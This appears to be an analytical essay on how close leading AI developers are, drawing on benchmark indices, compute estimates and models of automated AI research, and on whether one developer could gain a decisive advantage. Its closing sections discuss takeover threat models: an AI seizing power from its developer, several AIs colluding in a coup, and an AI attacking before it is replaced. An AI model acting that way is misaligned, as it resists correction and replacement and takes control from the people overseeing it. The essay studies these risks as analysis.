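Differences between chips and AI models help explain why OpenAI's lead shrank within about a year while Nvidia's margins held up. A chip factory takes years to build, and much of its performance comes from experience that a competitor can't buy. Programmers have also written a lot of software for Nvidia's chips, which makes switching expensive. Customers can switch AI models quickly, and rival developers can study a model by using it. If future models depend more on secret methods or on software built around one developer's system, their market will start to resemble the chip market.

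Nvidia's dominance may even have helped keep AI developers close together. Nvidia supplied chips to all the leading developers that Korinek and Vipra examined, so none of them had exclusive access to good hardware. The danger would be greater if a dominant chipmaker built the most powerful AI itself, or sold its best chips to only one developer.

### When a few developers would stop being close

Investment in AI has so far produced a small group of leading developers that stay fairly close to one another, much like the companies in Sutton's model. Christiano's argument depends only on their being close, since even two evenly matched developers can keep each other from jumping far ahead. But the conditions that keep them close could change.

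Spending might grow more slowly, which would lengthen the time lead even if total investment stayed at record levels. The leader might also keep its best model to itself. Newman pointed out that in spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers could use its Mythos model for all their work, while outsiders could use it only for cybersecurity. Rivals can't copy a model they can't access, and the model might also speed up the leader's own research.

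A data feedback loop could also widen the gap between developers. A better model attracts more users, whose conversations provide data for improving it further. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models how strongly new data improves a model against how quickly old data loses its value. When the first effect is strong enough relative to the second, the market tends towards monopoly, even if no developer behaves unfairly.

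The threshold works like the one for self-improvement. Suppose a developer is 10% ahead, and each percentage point of lead brings in enough extra data to add another 0.5 points. The lead levels off at 20%. If each point adds 0.9 instead, the lead levels off at 100%, and if each point adds 1.1, it never stops growing.

The paper argues that AI is moving toward the threshold as developers rely more on users' ratings and AI-generated data. The evidence for this is weak. Korinek and Vipra say that user data isn't the main source of better models, and they cite research showing that a company with less data can catch up if each extra piece of data is worth much less than the last. OpenAI had by far the most users in 2023 but still lost its lead.

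A small group is also fragile. Suppose three developers are equally advanced, and each has a 20% chance of dropping out over the next two years because of a funding crisis, a scandal or bad management. If these risks are independent, there is about a 10% chance that no more than one will be left. With eight developers, the chance is less than one in 10,000. But the risks aren't independent, because the developers share some investors and buy chips from the same suppliers. A crash in AI shares or a war over Taiwan could hit all of them at once, and the one with the most cash or computers might be the only one able to carry on.

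## How far apart are the leading developers?

The best public evidence on how close the leading developers are comes from benchmarks, standard tests that researchers give to many AI models. Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

A plain average wouldn't work, because few models have taken every test, and a model that took only hard ones would look weak. Epoch AI instead estimates an ability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and steepness *a* for each benchmark, so that a model's expected score is

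1/(1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

If a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.2, a model with an ability of 130 should score about 12%, one at 140 should score 50%, and one at 150 should score 88%. Researchers can then compare two models that have no test in common, as long as other models have taken both sets of tests. The units are arbitrary, and the scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, has an ability of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, has an ability of 150.

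### How often the lead has changed

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, from its release in March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then until June 2026, and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of them, at 98 days.

According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model changed 17 times, but often one OpenAI model replaced another. A later edition of Epoch AI's index also shows 17 changes, and only nine of them put a different company in the lead. Only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have ever led. Between February 2024 and June 2026, OpenAI led about 80% of the time, including three stretches of roughly six or seven months. Google led twice, for about three weeks each time, and Anthropic led for the rest.

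But OpenAI's rivals were usually close behind. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, it scored four points below the leader, GPT-5.5 Pro. OpenAI had first passed Opus 4.8's score 12 weeks earlier.

Many of the changes of leader are also too small to be sure of, because Epoch AI counts any increase. GPT-5 Pro took the top spot from GPT-5 by 0.3 points. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is 0.8 points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro in the later edition and 0.3 points behind it in the earlier one. Old scores shift whenever benchmarks are added to the index, and Epoch AI had just added seven when its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) appeared in July.

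Anthropic's Fable 5 still led at the beginning of August, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 5 less than 1.5 points behind. In September Epoch AI scored OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra at 167. The best score has been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. At that rate, Astra was about four months of progress ahead of Fable 5. But Astra tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on a competing index from Artificial Analysis (2026), so it isn't clear that OpenAI had pulled ahead of Anthropic.

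### How far behind the followers are

Researchers have measured the lag mostly for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and for Chinese models. The two groups overlap a great deal because Chinese developers make most of the best open-weight models.

| Followers | Test | Lag behind the best closed or American models |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, estimate of October 2025 | General index | 3 months (7 points) |
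| Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | General index | 4 months (8 points) |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | British government's hacking tests | 4–7 months |
| Open-weight models, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking index | 6–7 months |
| Chinese models since 2023 | General index | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |

All but one of these figures come from Epoch AI, which lists most of its estimates in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

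A four-month lag is not quite consistent with an eight-point gap, since at 14 points a year the frontier takes about seven months to rise eight points. Part of the reason is probably how researchers measure the lag. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) counts back from an open model's release to the first closed model that was as good. By this method, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was 3.4 months behind because it matched GPT-5.4, although the best closed model was already nine points ahead. An open model is also closest to the frontier on the day it comes out, and the gap then grows until the next open release.

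The choice of tests matters just as much. On Epoch AI's index, the first closed model at least as good as GLM-5.2 came out almost seven months before it, double the lag yaroslavvb found using the Artificial Analysis index.

Chinese developers may now trail by less than their seven-month average. Epoch AI's comparison found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, but it appears to stop in early 2026. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3. The first American model to reach that level had come out 4.4 months earlier. But Kimi K3's true score could plausibly be anywhere from about 155 to 160, which would put it between three and seven months behind.

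Hacking tests are more relevant to a takeover than general ones. Britain's AI Security Institute, or AISI, found that GLM-5.2 was about as good as Anthropic's best model of February 2026 at short hacking tasks, but only about as good as Anthropic's best model of November 2025 at longer attacks on simulated networks. AISI had found a wider lag of 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of earlier open models. But in April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. GLM-5.2 hadn't matched those jumps, so it could be just four months behind the best models and still be much weaker. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, also judged it significantly worse at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

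It's hard to tell from these figures whether followers are catching up. They lag by less than they did behind GPT-4. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich. Since late 2025, though, the estimated lag on the general index has grown slightly, while AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking has shrunk.

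### How many developers are near the front?

Epoch AI's scores also show whether the leading group has grown or shrunk as spending rose. This table counts the developers whose best scored model was within four or ten points of the leader at the start of each August:

| Year | Leading model | Developers within 4 points, including the leader | Developers within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 1 | 3 |
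| 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 8 |
| 2025 | o3-pro | 4 | 7 |
| 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 8 |

The wider group grew quickly after 2023 and then stayed about the same size. The inner group grew to five and then shrank to two, OpenAI and Anthropic. These counts are rough, since some models have no score and others fall just outside a cut-off. In 2025, for example, Anthropic missed the inner group by half a point.

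If the gap is measured in months instead of points, the leading group grew from five developers in 2024 to eight in 2026, even though most of its members had fallen further behind in ability. Before reasoning models, the best scores rose by about six points a year, so a developer four points behind in 2024 was about eight months behind. In 2026, eight months of progress was worth about nine points, and eight developers were within nine points of the leader.

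### Who has the computing power?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each of the five best-equipped American developers was using at the end of 2025. The unit is one Nvidia H100 chip, so a chip that can do twice as many basic operations per second counts as two (Epoch AI, *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). The calculation in the last column assumes that OpenAI's computing power, which rose about 4.5-fold in 2025, grew steadily through the year.

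| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% range | Months since OpenAI had that much |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 1 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 3 |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 4 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 8 |

The estimate for Anthropic is less certain than its range suggests. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), it relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, which had an obvious interest in the answer, told investors how much power Anthropic's data centres had. Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, and a developer with 42% of OpenAI's computing would be seven months behind rather than three. Either way, the gap was probably closing. Anthropic had an estimated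 54% as much computing as OpenAI at the end of 2024 and 68% a year later.

These figures include the chips that serve customers. OpenAI used only about half of its computing power for research and training in 2025, and a company with fewer users could have put a larger share into its next model.

Together, the five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had 15–20% between them, but their share is growing. If they had 20% and quadrupled their computing every year while the world's total tripled, they would have 40% after about two and a half years. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle own about two-thirds of all AI computing, up from about 60% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI.

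Computing power alone doesn't determine who makes the best model. Google had nearly as much as OpenAI at the end of 2025, but in August 2026 its best model was eight points behind the leader. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, scored higher than anything from Google, Meta or SpaceXAI. Epoch AI estimates that training another Chinese model, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, took about a fiftieth of the computing used for xAI's Grok 4. V4 Pro, which came out nine months later, scored slightly higher, though the computing figure for Grok 4 is speculative.

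### Why public rankings can mislead

A ranking by release date doesn't show who had the best model first. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 but didn't release it until the following April. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in between and led the index for about three weeks. If o3 was already as good in December as it was in April, OpenAI had the better model during those weeks too, and two of the nine changes in the lead were due only to release timing.

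Restricted models create a bigger problem. Epoch AI's data lists Claude Mythos Preview and an unreleased Google DeepMind mathematics system without scores. In June 2026, Anthropic described Fable 5 as "a Mythos-class model that we've made safe for general use". If the Mythos Preview that AISI tested in April was about as capable as Fable 5, Anthropic was ahead for weeks while the index ranked OpenAI first. Anthropic later temporarily suspended customer access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

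The practice has continued with later models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports the model's scores with its safeguards on, which may lower them. Fable 5.2 shares a safety report with Mythos 5.2, a more restricted model. The companies' best internal systems could therefore be further apart than their products, or closer together if several companies are holding back similar models.

Index points also don't measure power. A ten-point lead might come from better mathematics and have no military use, while a small lead in hacking could matter a great deal. A model can also be dangerous without being near the top. In October 2026, Epoch AI's researchers used GLM 5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack. An AI that is half a year behind could therefore still cause harm, although it might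 not be able to stop a stronger one.

Distillation, the practice of training a model on a leader's answers, may also help followers keep up, and leaders have begun to resist it. Addy Osmani, a software engineer, notes that Fable has a safeguard against distillation and that Anthropic won't publish how it works, because competitors could use the details to get around it. A follower that relies on distillation might fall more than four months behind if the leader stopped releasing its models.

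### Has investment kept developers close?

As of late 2026, heavy investment in AI has not let any one company pull far ahead. No model has led for even four months since GPT-4, while the largest technology companies have nearly tripled their annual spending on data centres and other equipment over the same period. A dozen or so American and Chinese developers have models that would have led the world a year earlier.

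But the evidence that investment brought the leading developers closer together is weak. There is only one long lead to compare with the short ones, because the public index doesn't cover models from before 2023. How long a developer stays on top also depends on how often companies release models. Two equally good developers that each release one model a year, taking turns, will swap the lead every six months. If each releases three a year, they will swap it every two months, even though they are no closer in ability than before.

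Close competition could also cause higher spending, since a company that sees a rival just behind it has a good reason to spend more. And several big spenders fell back. Meta was one point behind the leader in August 2024 and more than 14 points behind a year later. xAI was less than a point behind in August 2025 and almost nine behind the following summer. Chinese developers stayed within months of the frontier despite American limits on the chips they could buy. If money were the main thing keeping developers close, we would expect Meta and xAI to have done better and the Chinese companies to have done worse.

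Money was probably necessary, since frontier models are expensive to train, but copying, published research and staff changing jobs may have done as much to keep the gaps small. Restricted models such as Mythos could help separate these causes. If rivals match Mythos as quickly as they matched models that anyone could use, investment and independent research played a larger part. If they take much longer, the gaps since 2024 were short in large part because the leaders were willing to sell access to their best models.

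## Could one developer still pull decisively ahead?

The leading developers have stayed within months of one another so far, but a lead of a few months could matter much more if AI progress speeds up. Kokotajlo made this argument in 2019 against people who thought a gradual takeoff ruled out a single winner. They said no project could invent more than the rest of the world combined, and everyone else would unite against a front-runner.

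Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted a picture of the future he had heard from Christiano, something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Even so, he saw at least a 30% chance that a single AI project, or a single AI, would become able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

### Thirty years of progress in three

His argument starts with imaginary wars between countries from different eras. He measures military strength in Elo points, where a 400-point advantage means winning about 90% of the time. He guesses that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and became obsolete themselves a decade or so later. He concludes that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world at several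 points in the last 300 years. No country ever got that far ahead, because a few others were always close behind.

If progress becomes 10 times as fast, what would have taken 30 years takes three. If it becomes 100 times as fast, the same progress takes less than four months. Kokotajlo therefore thought a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be decisive.

A project can build a decisive lead without inventing more than everyone else combined. Suppose the world publishes 1,000 useful ideas a year, the leader keeps another 50 secret, and the second-best project keeps 30. Both can use the published ideas, so the leader gains 20 ideas a year on its rival even though it produces a small share of the total.

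To stay ahead, the leader also has to keep its secrets. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up only slightly, since the people involved would still work in ordinary companies and governments. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still built its bomb four years after the United States. Such delays would matter more if progress were faster. If stolen plans take three months to reach a rival and progress is 100 times as fast, the plans arrive out of date by 25 years of progress at the old pace.

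Secrecy costs money too, because a developer that hides its best technology can't sell it. But when Kokotajlo was writing, DeepMind was losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year, so he thought a leading project could run on investors' money for about five years. Britain had tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. Kokotajlo thought a single AI project would leak much less than a whole economy.

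In the scenario he found plausible, the leading companies stop publishing, and the leader's advantage shrinks from a year to six months. He compared those six months to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but at the speeds he started with, they equal only 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead would meet his 30-year standard only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

### A country can't take its suppliers with it

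One reader objected that Germany in 1939 depended on the trade and industry of its time. If it had been moved to 1910, it couldn't have bought from Tsarist Russia what the Soviet Union later sold it, and European industry couldn't have supplied enough good steel for its army or enough petrol to keep its tanks running. Kokotajlo thought Germany could have conquered western Europe first and reorganised industry there, but he admitted the reader might be right. The reader also pointed to Afghanistan, where the United States had far better weapons than its opponents and still suffered a political defeat.

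The objection also applies to AI developers. They depend on other companies for chips and electricity, and on governments that could shut them down. A brilliant model doesn't end that dependence by itself, so a coalition might stop the leading developer by cutting off its supplies. Kokotajlo doubted that rivals could easily pool their research, because research depends on talented people talking face to face. But refusing to sell chips to the leader requires much less cooperation than running a joint laboratory.

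He imagined a company gaining control of the American government rather than going to war with it. The company would do this through lobbying and activism that AI had made much more effective, probably after its own AI had gained control of the company. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead of the others and win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could.

### The mistake Kokotajlo found

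A few months after publishing the argument, Kokotajlo noticed a serious error that his critics had missed. He explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time.

Suppose a leader has 300 secret ideas and its rival gains 100 ideas a year, so the rival is three years behind. If progress everywhere becomes ten times as fast, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year and can make up those 300 in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader now needs 3,000 secret ideas, as many as a 30-year lead would have required at the old pace. Even if the leader gained 1,100 ideas a year and its rival 1,000, it would take 27 years to build a lead of 3,000.

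Kokotajlo compares two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As the cars speed up, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's progress comes from public discoveries instead, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The first car gains a little distance but loses most of its lead in time.

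In the improved version of his argument, Kokotajlo still holds that faster progress shortens the lead needed for a decisive advantage. Several opposing forces determine whether a project can keep such a lead. A leader may attract more talent and investment, get more data from its users, and lobby for rules that keep competitors out. But it may also lose sales by hoarding its technology, or lose its secrets to spies and departing staff. Kokotajlo had thought these forces favoured the leader overall, but he now counts the automatic shrinking of time leads as a large factor against it.

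He thought a single winner was still possible. A company that did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would, he thought, probably be able to pull decisively ahead. He also still thought, with some hesitation, that a decisive lead was more likely with AI than with earlier technologies, because leaks and spying wouldn't speed up as much as the research.

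The correction helps the investment argument only while developers share most of their progress. It helps less as the leaders publish less and keep more of their best models to themselves.

### When AI does the research

Automated research could weaken the wind further, since more of the leader's progress would come from AI researchers that its rivals can't hire.

Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another and each now makes one unit of progress a month, so the gap is three units. A new AI then doubles the leader's pace, and six months later a better one doubles it again. The follower builds equivalent AIs three months after the leader each time.

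During the first three months, the leader makes six units of progress and the follower makes three, so the gap grows from three units to six. After the second doubling, it grows to 12. The follower is still three months behind, but that lag now amounts to a year of progress at today's pace. The best score on Epoch AI's index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so the gap on that index would grow from 3.5 points to 14.

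The result is very different if the follower speeds up at another time, or not at all:

| When the follower speeds up | Capability gap after a year | Time lead after a year |
|---|---|---|
| At the same moment as the leader | 3 units | About 3 weeks |
| Three months after the leader | 12 units | 3 months |
| Never | 27 units | 27 months |

If the leader sells a follower the AI that does the research, the follower speeds up at the same time and might even overtake the leader. *Parker Whitfill's Quick takes* describes a scenario in which OpenAI uses GPT-6 to train GPT-7, and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. A competitor could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 without having paid for the earlier steps. Whitfill offers this as a reply to people such as Amodei, who has argued that recursive self-improvement could make America's lead over China permanent.

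Whitfill's competitor needs access to GPT-8, which many researchers doubt it would get. *AI Isn't Just Improving*, by Exploring ChatGPT, describes a 2026 paper in which 17 of 25 researchers expected AI companies or governments to increasingly keep advanced coding and research systems for their own use.

A follower that can't buy the leader's AI can still build its own. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes all the major American developers as automating their research at the same time. If that is right, the middle row of the table is more realistic than the last, and the main danger is a capability gap that grows while the leader's lead in time looks harmless.

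### How much of the research does AI do?

Anthropic has published a lot of detail about this, nearly all of it self-reported. It says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, and that in the second quarter a typical engineer contributed eight times as much code a day as in 2024. It admits that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that people produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. The company thinks the real figure was somewhat lower.

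In September Anthropic published a broader measure. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the areas Anthropic measured ran without people. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* adds that the company plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data, which would make such figures easier to trust.

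In July, OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used for internal coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. This is the company's best-known figure, but it is harder to interpret because the share could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%, and the second would be far more important.

METR's survey found smaller effects. Technical workers thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, though they were also judging their own work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* describes a more objective test that METR then gave six AI models. It used a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 successive records had made training 33 times as fast. The models started from the 78th record and could spend up to $10,000 on computing. AI agents have made only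 small contributions to the contest so far.

This seems to contradict one of Anthropic's results. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

The starting points probably explain much of the difference. People had already found most of the easy improvements in the contest, and Anthropic warns that its figure depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original code leaves. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps people pick apples, because agents so far seem to find only the easy improvements, the low-hanging fruit.

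AI models are still weak at choosing what to work on. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude, which could see how the work turned out, rated the suggestion from one of those models, Mythos Preview, better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But when the researcher had made a good choice, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

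### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

In a self-sustaining acceleration, AI progress keeps getting faster even if the number of human researchers and computers stays constant. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that this isn't happening yet.

The calculation compares the research effort needed to improve a model with how much the better model speeds up further research. To gain one point on Epoch AI's index from better algorithms alone, developers must make them about 15% more efficient. In recent years, a 1% increase in research effort has produced roughly a 1% gain in efficiency, so the loop sustains itself only if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents appeared, the gain has been about 9% per point, according to a rough estimate based on how much AI is reported to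 help engineers.

The 15% threshold depends on algorithms becoming three times as efficient every year, but one estimate the economists cite is tenfold. At that rate, with everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, which AI has already passed. Cunningham and colleagues also think the 9% figure has been rising, and they stress that their data and model are very uncertain.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report from a workshop of specialists that the most extreme outcomes would be hard to detect or rule out in advance, partly because outsiders depend on what companies choose to publish.

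A developer could still pull ahead without a self-sustaining loop. In the example with two developers, the gap quadruples after the pace doubles twice, even if the acceleration stops there.

### Would automation favour the leader?

Several analyses suggest that one developer could still pull decisively ahead. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that once AI can do all AI research, better software could plausibly keep speeding up progress without new hardware. A leader that already had enough chips could then keep improving after its suppliers cut it off, which would weaken a coalition's best means of stopping it.

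MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, while human institutions keep working at their usual speed. If the Cuban missile crisis had happened ten times as fast, it would have lasted 31 hours. A government that took six months to respond to a developer pulling ahead would be responding to technology as outdated as five-year-old technology is today.

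Money could also strengthen the leader. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson et al., 2026) combines a technological loop, in which research in one field helps others, with an economic loop, in which AI progress and investment increase each other. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the economic loop can work inside a single company. But a leader that hides its best AI gives up some of the revenue that drives this loop.

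The strongest reason to expect limits, which Erdil and Barnett gave, is that researchers need computing power for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to the final training of its models, and the rest went to experiments and other development work. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also allow for diminishing returns when many AIs work in parallel, and for software eventually reaching its limits.

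Progress might come in spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminates the computing that process needs, training becomes only twice as efficient. The leader would surge ahead and then stall, and a follower three months behind would reach the same limit three months later.

Theft could end a lead more suddenly. Aschenbrenner (2024) expected superintelligence to give a country a decisive economic and military advantage, but he thought American AI companies were practically handing their most important secrets to China. A rival that stole the leader's model would immediately catch up in software, though it would still need enough chips to run the model. A strategy paper that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark discusses leaves open whether anyone can gain a decisive lead, because the technology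 may spread too easily.

A developer could also get ahead because its rivals stop. Anthropic notes that if one company paused alone, it would change who was in front without prompting the wider debate the world needs. Once research runs at four times today's pace, a company that pauses for six months would lose what now takes two years to achieve, so the leaders would find it much harder to stop for safety reasons just when they most needed to.

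### A developer's takeover or its AI's?

A company whose AI gives it a decisive advantage might use that advantage to seize power, but the AI might also seize power from the company. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat these as separate dangers. Kokotajlo was mainly worried about the AI seizing power. He thought a project that controlled its AI might help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects instead of taking over.

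Alexander doubts that winning an AI race would help a developer much. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he notes that no country rules the world because it had electricity or cars first, since the others soon had them too. He thinks a lead in AI would be decisive only in a very fast takeoff, when an AI might improve itself enormously overnight. But its developer would then have no time to find and fix the faults in each version, so the AI probably wouldn't do what its developer wanted. The example with two developers suggests a middle case, in which a gap could become very large over a year or two and still leave some time for testing.

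Having several developers protects people much better against a takeover by a developer than against one by an AI. Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* recommends sharing the most advanced systems with several groups, checking those systems for secret loyalties, and having governments buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier. If one company's AI secretly obeyed its chief executive, officials could use other companies' AI to expose and resist the plot.

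Those other systems help less if they also want to take over. Suppose there are three leading AIs, each with an independent 30% chance of being willing to seize power. The chance that all three are willing is less than 3%, so people will almost certainly have at least one trustworthy system on their side. But the chance that at least one is willing is 66%, compared with 30% if there is only one developer. The extra developers therefore make people safer only if defence can keep up with attack.

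The chances probably aren't independent, because leading developers use similar training methods, hire one another's staff, and sometimes train their models on answers from a competitor's model. If the three AIs are either all safe or all unsafe, there is a 30% chance that all of them are willing to seize power, and having three developers provides no protection. Kokotajlo thinks the systems might then form a coalition and overthrow the people in charge, as generals might in a coup. They would have to trust one another, and one of them might do better by reporting the others, but nobody knows how such systems would bargain.

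Close competition could even lead an AI to attack sooner. Sotala argues that an AI that expects people to destroy it may attack before it is sure it can survive without them. In a tight race, developers would keep replacing their models with better ones, so an AI that wanted to take over would have a reason to act before it was replaced.
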